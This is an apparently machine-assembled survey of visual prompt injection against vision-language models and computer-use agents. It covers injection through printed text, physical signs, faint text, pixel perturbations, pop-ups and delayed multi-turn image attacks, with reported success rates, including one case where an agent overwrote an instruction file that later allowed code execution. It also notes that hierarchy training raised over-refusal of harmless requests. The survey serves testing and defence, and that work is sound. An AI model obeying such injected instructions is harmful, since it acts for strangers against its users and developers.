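# Prompt-injection attacks on vision-language models and how far red-teaming reduces them

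## How instructions in an image reach a vision-language model

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. Research papers also call these models large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multimodal large language models. People use them to read documents, describe photographs and interpret charts, and most widely used chatbots can now do this. Some also work as computer-use agents, which operate a computer or browser, often using screenshots.

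In a prompt injection attack, untrusted input, such as an email or web page, carries instructions that the model follows against the wishes of its user or developer. When the instructions arrive through an image, video or screenshot, the attack is a visual prompt injection. Developers look for this weakness by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its flaws. They try to reduce it by adversarial training, which means fine-tuning a model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them and finish the user's task.

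In a harmless example, a user photographs a café receipt and asks a model for the total, which is £11.40. A sentence printed at the foot of the receipt asks any AI system reading it to mention the café's loyalty card. The user wants only the total, so if the model also recommends the card, the café has influenced the answer without being part of the conversation.

### From pixels to tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The model predicts the next token from the sequence so far, adds that token to the sequence and repeats. A photograph has to be converted into a compatible form before the model can use it.

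In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) break the process into three operations. An encoder E turns each input X into a representation, Z = E(X). A fusion function f combines the image and text representations, Z_joint = f(Z_image, Z_text). A decoder g generates the output from the joint representation, Y = g(Z_joint).

LLaVA, an open model from 2023, has one of the simplest designs of this kind. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one vector for each. LLaVA multiplies each vector by a matrix of learned weights to give it the length that the language model expects. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, go before the tokens of the user's question, and the language model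 processes them all as one sequence.

Unlike LLaVA, DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) keeps the image vectors out of the token sequence and adds layers that pass information from them to the text tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (2024) uses one sequence, as LLaVA does, but accepts images of any resolution and puts special markers before and after each image. The companies behind the leading commercial models have mostly not published their architectures, so any account of how those models process images is based on open models.

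The encoder applies the same operation to every square of the receipt, whether it contains the total or the sentence about the loyalty card. At 224 pixels most of the small print would blur, but newer models accept much larger images, which helps them read the café's sentence as well as the prices.

### Why text in a picture can act as an instruction

A designer cannot solve the problem by preventing the model from reading text in images, because the model must read the receipt to find the total the user asked for. The printed text then influences the next token through the same computation as the typed question, and training has taught the model to carry out requests that appear in its input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models in general only predict the next token and have no separate internal categories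 for data and instructions.

Chat applications wrap each message in tags that give its role: system or developer for the people who run the application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for material such as search results. An outsider normally has no control over these tags, but each tag covers a whole message, which can contain text from several authors. The photograph of the receipt usually arrives inside the user's message, so one user tag encloses both the question the user typed and the sentence the café printed.

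Markers around the image help only in part, because they show where the picture begins and ends but not who wrote the words in it or whether the user wants the model to act on them. When a user pastes someone else's text into a message without quotation marks, the model lacks even those boundaries. Sometimes the user does want the model to act on the words in a picture, as when someone photographs their own handwritten to-do list and asks an assistant to work through it.

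OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives images, quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs "no authority by default". The model should treat any instructions in them as information unless a user or developer delegates authority to them in ordinary text. Under this rule, the café's sentence is only part of what the receipt says, while the to-do list gains authority from the user's request. OpenAI states in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the rule.

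Words in an image can take the place of a prompt. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Image-based Prompt Injection* that GPT-4-turbo often followed instructions written in a picture when it was given no text prompt. Because the test included no user request, it does not show which the model would follow if the two conflicted.

### Who attacks, whom it harms and what counts as success

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the end user of an application supplies the hostile instruction, from indirect prompt injection, where the instruction comes from third-party content that the model reads during a task. A visual prompt injection can be either, since "visual" describes the channel. The café's sentence is indirect because the user neither wrote it nor wants it followed. If an employee wrote a similar sentence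 on a receipt before submitting it to an employer's automated expense checker, the injection would be direct.

Researchers often discuss two other attacks alongside these. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce content its developer forbids. A misclassification attack makes the model misidentify its input, for instance through an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker finds by optimisation.

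| Attack | Who attacks | Whom it harms | What counts as success | Example with a receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer or operator of the application | The model follows the user where the developer's instructions should prevail | An employee adds a request to the expense checker |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Usually the user | The model follows the third party's instruction | The café gets its loyalty card into the answer |
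| Jailbreak | The user | The developer, and anyone whom the content endangers | The model produces forbidden content | The user hides a forbidden request in the picture |
| Misclassification | Anyone who can alter the image | Whoever relies on the answer | The model gives a wrong answer | Altered pixels turn £11.40 into £17.40 |

A model that misclassifies an image is still doing the user's task, but badly, whereas a model under injection follows someone else's instructions and may still report the total correctly. A test that checks only the total would miss the café's attack in that case. If the café simply printed a false total, the model would repeat it without following any injected instruction, so training it to ignore instructions in images would not help.

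The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is less clear. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison complained that people kept calling jailbreaks prompt injection. He defined prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's safety training. Some attacks fit both definitions, such as a user's message that poses as the developer's to obtain forbidden content.

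Much of the literature on attacks against multimodal models concerns attacks other than injection. Jain and colleagues sorted 65 empirical works by the attacker's main goal. Fourteen dealt with taking control of the model's behaviour, 20 with wrong outputs, 21 with jailbreaks and other safety failures, and 11 with corrupting the training data (one work counted twice). Images or video featured in 58 of the 65. A model's good results against altered pixels or forbidden requests therefore do not show that it resists injection. A jailbroken model produces bad text, but the damage from an injection depends on what the application can access. A receipt reader can at worst give a bad answer, while an assistant with access to the user's email could send messages.

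### From typographic attacks to indirect injection

Text in images misled vision models before anyone spoke of prompt injection. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) found units in CLIP that responded to a thing whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. This property also made CLIP easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as the electronic device named on the label. They called this a typographic attack, and the term now covers any use of readable text in an image to change a model's output or behavior. CLIP only matches pictures with captions, so a label could change its classification but could not make it follow an instruction. Text in an image could do so once developers connected similar encoders to language models that follow instructions.

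The term "prompt injection" comes from text-only systems. A Twitter user used it in May 2022, and it spread after Willison (2022) independently proposed it that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were then building applications by joining a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate, to whatever text the customer entered. Riley Goodside had just shown that the entered text could override the fixed instruction, even when that instruction warned the model about tricks. Willison compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, so that the data can never run as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but in an April 2023 update he called it extremely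 difficult, if not impossible, to build on current architectures. In 2025 the NCSC similarly warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection has been.

In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues, in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection and showed that an attacker without access to the conversation can leave instructions in content that an application will later retrieve. This changed who was at risk, since earlier examples had mostly involved a mischievous user working against a developer. By that October, Willison was documenting image-based injections against GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

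### The instruction hierarchy

Developers can try to teach a model to separate commands from data if it has no built-in way to do so. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system messages take precedence over user messages, and user messages over third-party content. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that agrees with those above it and ignore one that conflicts with them, or refuse if it cannot proceed otherwise.

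The training used two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a compound request into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. In the receipt example, that answer is "£11.40", with no mention of a loyalty card and no refusal. To generate injections for web browsing, they trained a second language model as an automated red-teamer and rewarded it when it misled the first. They treated every instruction on a website as one the model should ignore.

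They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a similar model trained without the hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. But in two tests made up of harmless requests that resembled attacks, the trained model refused more often than the baseline did.

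All of this concerned text. Wallace and colleagues noted that images and audio can also carry injected instructions, but left them to future work. There was also no settled view of how images should rank. A prompt they wrote for comparison ranked instructions in images above text from tools, whereas the *Model Spec* of 2025 gives no authority to either.

Later work has refined the scheme, again for text. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and describes training GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts that a short program can grade. In tests built from an online game of attack and defence, the model's score for following the developer's instruction over the user's rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Scores for mathematics and science held steady, but a measure of how well people liked the answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.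 *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, up from three or four in earlier published training methods.

### Injection as confusion about roles

A hierarchy helps only if the model can tell which level a piece of text belongs to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models fail at this because they infer a text's source more from how it sounds than from its tag.

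To measure this, the researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. For a token t with activation h_t, it gives the probability P(user | h_t) that the model represents the token as the user's, which they call "Userness". They then presented real users' messages to four open models under a tool tag. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it would be expected to fall to about zero if the tag alone determined how the model represents a token's role.

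The measure also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a private file while it summarised a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command scored lowest on Userness and 70% of the time when it scored highest. This correlation could have other causes, but a separate experiment with a different text attack makes a causal reading more plausible. When the researchers reworded the injected passages but kept their argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

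Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations, which is a strong claim to base on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) puts much more weight on the tags. It argues that training does teach models to give text more influence when it carries a privileged label, so an application that labels content wrongly gives an attacker that influence. The two accounts are compatible if tags have some influence but wording overrides them when the two conflict. On either account the receipt remains a risk, because the café's sentence sits under the user's tag and is phrased like a user's request. But both accounts rest on experiments with text, which did not test whether models attribute a sentence to the user as strongly when it arrives as image tokens.

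The role-confusion account also suggests two reasons why a model might pass a test. It might ignore the café's sentence because it treats everything printed on a receipt as the receipt's content, in which case new wording should make no difference. Or it might have learned from its training examples that requests for advertising tend to be attacks, in which case an unfamiliar request could still get through. A test made up only of familiar attacks cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely mostly on memorised patterns, but Wallace and colleagues found gains on attacks left out of training, which suggests that some of the learning is more general.

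## Image attacks a test should cover

Published attacks get an instruction into an image in four main ways. The attacker can write it in plain letters, like the sentence at the foot of the receipt in the café example, or print it on an object that a camera will see, such as a poster on the café wall. The attacker can also write it so faintly that people overlook it, as with ink barely darker than the receipt paper, or alter the pixels in a pattern that contains no readable text but still steers the model, as in an ordinary-looking photograph of a cake on the café's website. Attacks through screenshots use the same methods.

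The attacks also differ in the access they require. Jain and colleagues use three standard levels. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A grey-box attacker has only part of the system, such as the image encoder. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the responses. Of the 65 works they analysed, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 covered several levels. For injection, it also matters whether the attacker knows what the user will ask and whether the attacker can see the model's response and try again. The café's owner does not know what customers will ask about their receipts, but can test the attack beforehand on the same chatbot.

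### Readable text

Attacks succeed most often in the least demanding tests. In one such test, Nagaraja and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo ordinary photographs with no user request. Each photograph had an instruction to output a meaningless string written on it in plainly visible letters. They tried twelve phrasings, and the model followed the instruction in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on the phrasing.

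In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) paired the injected text with a user's question. The user asked what a photograph of a tiger showed, while text in the photograph told the model to output a greeting (the easy version) or describe a cat (the hard version). As a control, Zhu also asked each model what text the photograph contained, and every model could read it. The open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters still failed to follow the injected text in either version. Llava-Next, with 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max followed only the easy version, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed both.

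This is more a demonstration than a measurement because it uses a single photograph, but any test should include the control question. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether a model ignored an injected instruction or could not read it, and a model that could not read it may fail as soon as a new version reads better. Zhu attributes the small models' results to a general weakness at following instructions, which is no more reassuring than being unable to read them.

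A realistic test needs more than a competing question. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, set four conditions for a practical attack:

- The user makes a specific request about the image.
- The attacker controls the image and nothing else.
- The attack produces a particular result that the attacker chose.
- The attacker has no access to the inside of the model.

They measured two harmful results: revealing private information from the conversation and making a tool call, the structured output a model uses to operate another program. A tool call either works or fails, and one misspelt name can make it fail.

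Under these conditions, earlier attacks with written instructions succeeded in at most 18% of cases against commercial models. The researchers' own attack succeeded in at least 47% of cases for tool calls on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and considerably more for private information. These are the most recent commercial models that any study in this section attacked. On three open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-27B, the attack's success rate exceeded 82%.

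Part of the increase came from new phrasing, which alone raised the average first-attempt success rate of tool-call attacks from 8.7% to 31.7%. The rest came from making the attacker adaptive. A language model revised the injected text based on the target's responses until the attack worked or a fixed number of queries ran out. The 47% therefore applies to a persistent attacker. A tester who used only the older attacks would have seen 18% or less on the same models and might have judged them fairly resistant.

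The low starting rate may reflect how models treat text in images. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may receive less training to follow instructions in images than in typed text, so they read the words in a picture but tend to treat them as data rather than instructions. If so, images offer some accidental protection, but the later results show that an attacker can easily get past it.

Three other findings affect what a test should include. An injection the researchers tuned for one commercial model still had some effect on other models and with other user requests, so an attacker may not need access to the exact system. Combining an injected image with injected text sometimes worked where the text alone had failed, and a test that examines each channel separately would miss this. The researchers also attacked OpenClaw, a working agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and connected to a public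 Discord channel. An outsider's image made the agent overwrite a trusted instruction file, which later allowed the attacker to run code on the owner's server.

### Text on physical objects

An attacker without access to a model or its files may still be able to put a sign in front of its camera. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tries to make the system output a chosen word this way. The attacker knows only public facts about the system, such as its name, and cannot see what users ask or how the system responds.

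The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in two simulators, one of city streets and one of building interiors. They wrote more than 100 user requests that involved answering questions, planning tasks or navigating, and counted an attack as successful if the chosen word appeared in the output. Success against GPT-4o ranged from 88% to 98% across the tasks and simulators. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, at 16% to 35%. Ling and colleagues suggest that it may simply be worse at reading text in images, which Zhu's control question would check.

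Ling and colleagues then repeated the navigation task with six of the models on a real wheeled vehicle, which sent camera images to a server and received driving commands. The attack's overall success rate was between 80% and 98%, depending on the model, but results varied more in the supporting tests. Llama 3.2 90B had the lowest overall rate, 80%, and its rate fell to 55% to 62% in the lighting tests and 5% with one type of object. Across the six models, the attack succeeded 81% to 99% of the time at the shortest distance and 5% to 36% at the longest. At the steepest viewing angle it succeeded 3% to 31% of the time, although the researchers describe it as highly robust to changes of viewpoint. Distance offers little protection to a moving system, because the text becomes easier to read as the vehicle approaches.

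Language affected some models much more than others. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o 95% of the time in English and 87% to 88% in Chinese, French and Spanish. For Llama 3.2 90B, the rate dropped from 92% in English to between 12% and 18% in the other three languages. A model's score in one language therefore does not reliably predict its score in another.

By the standards of Chen and colleagues, making a model output one word is an easy goal, but one word can be a complete command to a vehicle, such as an order to stop. The larger weakness of this evidence is that the models are old, from the generations of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1 and Llama 3.2. The researchers also acknowledge that they worked in fairly controlled surroundings. The results justify including printed text in a test of any system with a camera, but they do not show how often such text would succeed against a current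 model.

### Text that people are unlikely to notice

Some attackers make the text hard for people to see but legible to the model, because a customer might spot an odd sentence on a receipt and crop it out. These aims conflict. When Nagaraja and colleagues blended their instruction into the background of a photograph, the success rate fell from as much as 100% to between 10% and 64%, depending on the blending method. Smaller text also worked less well. In a separate series with visible lettering, none of 800 attempts succeeded at the smallest size and 303 did at the largest.

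As with Chen and colleagues, wording mattered even when the text looked the same. One added phrase raised the success rate from 41% to 64%. Here too, the model received no user request. The researchers estimated visibility partly from differences in pixel values, which are only a rough guide to what a person would notice.

Zhu applied a stricter limit, borrowed from research on adversarial perturbations. A digital image stores three colour values for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the limit is

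max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε,

where i runs over all the colour values. In words, no single value may change by more than ε. Papers usually rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps, and a value of 200 has to stay between 192 and 208. Each change is small, but a 672-by-672-pixel image has about 1.35 million such values, and the attacker may change all of them. Other bounds limit how many values change instead of how far each one moves.

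Within this limit, Zhu compared faint text with perturbations that spell nothing. The target model, Llava-Next-72B, had to identify the breed of cat or dog in each of 500 photographs from four options. Without an attack, it was right 91% of the time. An attack succeeded if the model gave the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted. With bounds of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, the best version of the faint text succeeded on 37.6%, 65.4% and 76.6% of the photographs. The perturbations succeeded on between 4.0% and 12.6%.

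The comparison was not entirely equal, because Zhu computed the perturbation on a smaller related model with the same image encoder and then transferred it to the 72-billion-parameter model. Computing it directly on the larger model would have taken a great deal of computing power. Zhu also notes that earlier successes with transferred perturbations mostly involved images of much lower resolution. Even so, the result shows that an attacker with little computing power and no access to a model's weights can do considerable damage with text that is hard to see.

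### Adversarial perturbations

A perturbation can steer a model without containing any words. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate and apply small pixel changes that make a chosen output more likely. If that output carries out the attacker's task, the attack is an injection rather than a misclassification.

Researchers began using perturbations for injection in 2023. Bagdasaryan and colleagues blended them into images and audio recordings in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. When a user asked about the file, the model gave the attacker's response or followed the attacker's instruction. Later that year, Bailey and colleagues published *Image Hijacks*. Chen and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that an optimised image could make a model produce a chosen string, leak the contents of its context or behave as if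 it had received a particular text prompt. These attacks relied on access to the model's weights, so it was unclear whether they would work on a model whose weights are secret.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, examined how attacks transfer between open models. Their attacker knows the user's question and the original picture but has no access to the target model's internals. The attacker computes the perturbation on other public models, aiming to make the target perform a different task from the one the user requested. In one test, the user asked about something else in a picture without a sheep, and the attacker wanted the target to name an animal and answer "sheep". This goal is close to misclassification, since a model that misclassified the picture as a sheep might give much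 the same answer.

Across six open models and three collections of images, the attack succeeded in 66.36% of cases on average. This figure assumes that the attacker computes the perturbations on the most effective source model for each target, which an attacker would not always know. The newest target, Qwen2.5-VL, was much harder to attack, with success rates of 12.75%, 20.59% and 29.41% on the three collections. An older perturbation method did better than the new one on two of these collections, so a test that includes only the latest published method may underestimate the risk. On the third collection, perturbations computed on Qwen2-VL, the target's predecessor, were about twice as effective as those computed on unrelated models. Image filters made the attack less successful but did not stop it completely.

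Limiting the size of the change also does not guarantee that people won't see it. Yang and colleagues found traces of the target, such as sheep-like patterns, in images from one of the earlier methods. Their own changes were less conspicuous by most of the similarity measures they used, but they did not report a test with human viewers.

An image usually stays in the model's input for the rest of a conversation. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, exploited this to delay the effect of a perturbation. In their scenario, a user finds an attractive photograph online and asks a model about it. The conversation continues normally until the user raises a topic the attacker chose in advance, and the model then gives the attacker's message. Their four messages recommended a stock, a political party, a phone and a car that does not exist.

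Researchers attacked three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, by altering images by no more than 8/255. An attack counted as successful only if the model produced the attacker's message on the intended topic and showed no trace of it earlier in the conversation. The attack worked on some images for every model and every message, and could still work after more than 25 unrelated exchanges. Qwen3-VL was generally more robust than Qwen2.5-VL. An attacker with the weights can test each image beforehand and publish only the ones that work, so the average success rate matters less than it might seem.

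Because of the delay, a tester who asks only one question about each image would see a normal answer and miss the attack. To detect it, the tester has to continue the conversation and raise topics on which an attacker might want to influence the user, such as purchases or elections.

Schlarmann and Hein needed the weights of a base model, but not those of the exact model under attack. Images they made for Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other groups had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private may therefore still be exposed. The researchers describe attacks on models available only through an online interface as an open challenge.

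### Transfer to closed models

How well perturbations transfer to closed models depends on what the attacker wants. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, write that earlier attacks succeeded in more than 90% of image-captioning tests, even against closed systems such as GPT-4o. Those attacks aimed to make the model describe a different picture, which is misclassification. Getting the model to produce an exact sentence or command is harder. When Chen and colleagues used two existing transfer attacks to try to get tool calls and private information, both had a 0% success rate on every model, open or commercial.

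Chen and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A classifier with K categories has only K possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible outputs of length L. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token tool call is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A perturbation that pushes the target model in roughly the right direction may change a classifier's category, but it is unlikely to make a language model produce one particular sequence.

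Ding and colleagues tried to overcome this by combining a perturbation with faint text containing the desired sentence. They found that the faint text alone had little influence unless the user asked about text in the image. The combination outperformed earlier methods on several closed models in two image-understanding tasks. Chen and colleagues later tested this attack in their own comparison, where its success rate on commercial models was no more than 18%. The two results are compatible because it is easier to make a model say a sentence in response to a general question than to make it call a tool while it works on a specific request.

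Whether text or perturbations work better also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues tested mostly older and smaller models, on which their perturbation succeeded in 66.36% of cases and an earlier attack that writes an instruction in the image succeeded in only 1.58%. On Zhu's larger model, faint text was much more effective than perturbations. On the commercial models that Chen and colleagues attacked, only written text worked. This pattern fits Zhu's observation that larger models are better at following what they read, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

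Tests of a closed commercial model should therefore give priority to text written in images and let the attacker adapt it. Perturbations deserve more attention if the weights of the model, or of a closely related one, are public. The 0% result covers only two existing methods, and a stronger one may appear, so it does not justify leaving perturbations out of tests of closed models.

### A jailbreak called prompt injection

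Some studies use "prompt injection" for a different kind of attack. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg study what they call typographic prompt injection. They took 1,000 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, turned each into a picture of text and sent it to four models with a typed instruction to follow the text in the picture. GPT-4o judged the responses and marked an attack as successful if the response contained any information that could help with the harmful purpose, even alongside warnings.

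In this set-up, the user is the attacker and explicitly tells the model, in typed text, to follow the instructions in the picture. A model that obeys has failed to refuse a harmful request, so the study measures jailbreaking.

| Model | Success with typed requests | Highest success with requests in images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
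| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

A model that refuses harmful requests can still be easy to manipulate through images. GPT-4o complied with fewer than 8% of the harmful requests in these results, but Ling and colleagues' printed instructions succeeded against it in 88% to 98% of simulated trials. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous content, and an instruction to stop or to mention a loyalty card isn't dangerous in itself.

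The study is still useful for what it reveals about legibility. Balakrishnan and colleagues used separate embedding models, which convert images and text into vectors, to measure how closely each picture matched its own text. They scaled both vectors to length 1 and calculated the distance between them:

d(p, I) = ‖ v(I)/‖v(I)‖ − v(p)/‖v(p)‖ ‖,

where v(I) is the vector for the picture and v(p) the vector for the text. The smaller the distance, the more often the attack succeeded. Across twelve sizes of lettering, the correlation between distance and success was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target. Each correlation rests on only twelve points, and very small lettering probably explains much of it, because it both increases the distance and makes the text unreadable.

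Heavily blurring the images reduced attack success on all four models, but the effect of rotating the text varied. Rotation cut success by roughly half for Mistral Large 3 and by 43% to 58% for Qwen3-VL, but hardly affected GPT-4o. The researchers also describe Claude as relatively stable under rotation, although their figures show a drop from 18.0% to about 9%. Testers should therefore not assume that one model's response to poor image quality will hold for another.

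A follow-up by Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, identified two factors behind these results: whether the model can read the text and whether it refuses to comply. The first applies equally to injection, but the second applies only when the injected instruction asks for something the model has learned to refuse.

### How the families compare

The table rates the evidence by how directly it applies to recent models, and separates perturbations by whether the attacker has the relevant weights.

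| Family | Access the attacker needs | Visibility to people | Evidence on current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Control of an image; an adaptive attacker also needs to query the model | Visible, though easy to overlook | Strongest: at least 47% for tool calls on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Chen and colleagues) |
| Text on physical objects | A place in the camera's view and public facts about the system | Visible, but it can pass for an ordinary sign | Weak: 80% to 98% on a real vehicle, all with older models (Ling and colleagues) |
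| Low-visibility text | Control of an image | Hard to notice | Weak: up to 64% on GPT-4-turbo without a user request (Nagaraja and colleagues) and up to 76.6% on one open model (Zhu) |
| Low-visibility text with a perturbation | Control of an image and public encoders | Hard to notice | Mixed: gains over earlier methods on closed models (Ding and colleagues), but at most 18% with more harmful goals (Chen and colleagues) |
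| Perturbation, weights available | The weights of the target or of the model behind it | Usually hard to notice | Moderate: effective on recent open models, including late in a conversation (Schlarmann and Hein) |
| Perturbation, transferred | Public models that resemble the target | Varies with the method | Weak: 13% to 29% on Qwen2.5-VL (Yang and colleagues) and 0% on commercial models for tool calls and private information (Chen and colleagues) |

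## Attacks on agents that work from screenshots

A computer-use agent works in a cycle. Its software takes a screenshot and sends it to a vision-language model, together with the user's request and a record of earlier steps. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing a few words. The software performs the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of steps. *SnapGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for injections in screenshots, treats the model as a function π:

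aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ).

Here p stands for the instructions from the developer and the user, hₜ for the history of screenshots and actions before step t, xₜ for the current screenshot and aₜ for the next action. An attacker who controls part of a web page can change xₜ but not p. The altered screenshot then becomes part of the history, so it can still affect the agent's choices after the page is no longer on screen.

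*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent whose model receives only the user's instruction and a screenshot of the visible part of the page, and replies with the coordinates of its next click. The model does not receive the page's address, which a careful person would check before typing a password.

An agent may act before anyone checks its output, whereas a chatbot's user can read an answer before acting on it. Each new screenshot can also contain text from another stranger, so a forty-step task gives attackers more openings than a single question about a receipt. If the user in the café example asked an agent to file the receipt with an employer, a sentence on the receipt could make the agent change the amount or submit other documents.

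### Pixels and page code

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that see only screenshots from agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons, links and fields, which their software extracts from the page's code. Visible writing on a web page usually reaches both screenshot-only and text-only agents, but screenshot-only agents never receive text hidden in the code, and adversarial image perturbations never reach text-only agents.

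In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 68 open-source web-agent projects and found that 67.7% gave the model a text version of the page and 39.8% gave it visual input such as a screenshot; some did both. They also tested text and vision versions of one agent, Browser Use, with seven models. Injections succeeded in 35.4% of cases against the text version and 40.6% against the vision version. With deceptive page designs, such as misleading advertisements and default selections, the rates were 37.1% and 36.2%.

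The gap was small in that comparison, but other studies found larger ones. Papers also use the terms inconsistently, and some use "browser-use agent" only for an agent that cannot leave the browser, regardless of what input it receives. A tester therefore has to check what the model received.

### Early evidence from pop-ups and messages

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang inserted pop-ups into two existing test environments, one for desktop tasks and one for websites. On average, agents built on five leading models of the time clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The test software ignored these clicks, so they could do no harm.

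The attacker in the main test also knew the user's request and the pop-up's exact position. For GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% when the attacker had to guess the request. It fell to 11.3% when the pop-up did not include its coordinates, because the model was bad at locating things on a screen rather than because of any defence.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, with injections in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. The attacker wanted the agent to leak private information, make unauthorised changes or both. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as attempted if the agent began the attacker's task and as successful if the agent finished it. Three language models judged each case by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels for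 98% of attempts and 95% of completions.

The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two programs. Anthropic's computer-use software works from screenshots and controls the whole machine, while Browser Use also reads page code but controls only the browser.

| Platform | Computer use: attempted | Computer use: completed | Browser Use: attempted | Browser Use: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% | 31.7% | 100% | 100% |
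| Booking.com | 59.4% | 36.7% | 100% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 19.4% | 16.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 59.0% | 46.2% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Email | 38.5% | 37.2% | 41.7% | 36.7% |

Page code alone cannot explain these differences, because Anthropic's software included its own defences against injection and the two agents faced different sets of attacker tasks. But the table does show that an agent's results on some sites can be a poor guide to its results on others. Browser Use looked defenceless on the three sites with pop-ups but was the safer of the two agents on Messenger.

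The completion rate can also understate the harm. Some agents uploaded a private file but failed to delete it afterwards as the attacker wanted, which counts as an attempt but not a success. The user's own task also affected how often agents attempted the attacker's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.67% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues suggest that sending information looks more plausible to an agent that is already writing a reply.

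### RedTeamCUA

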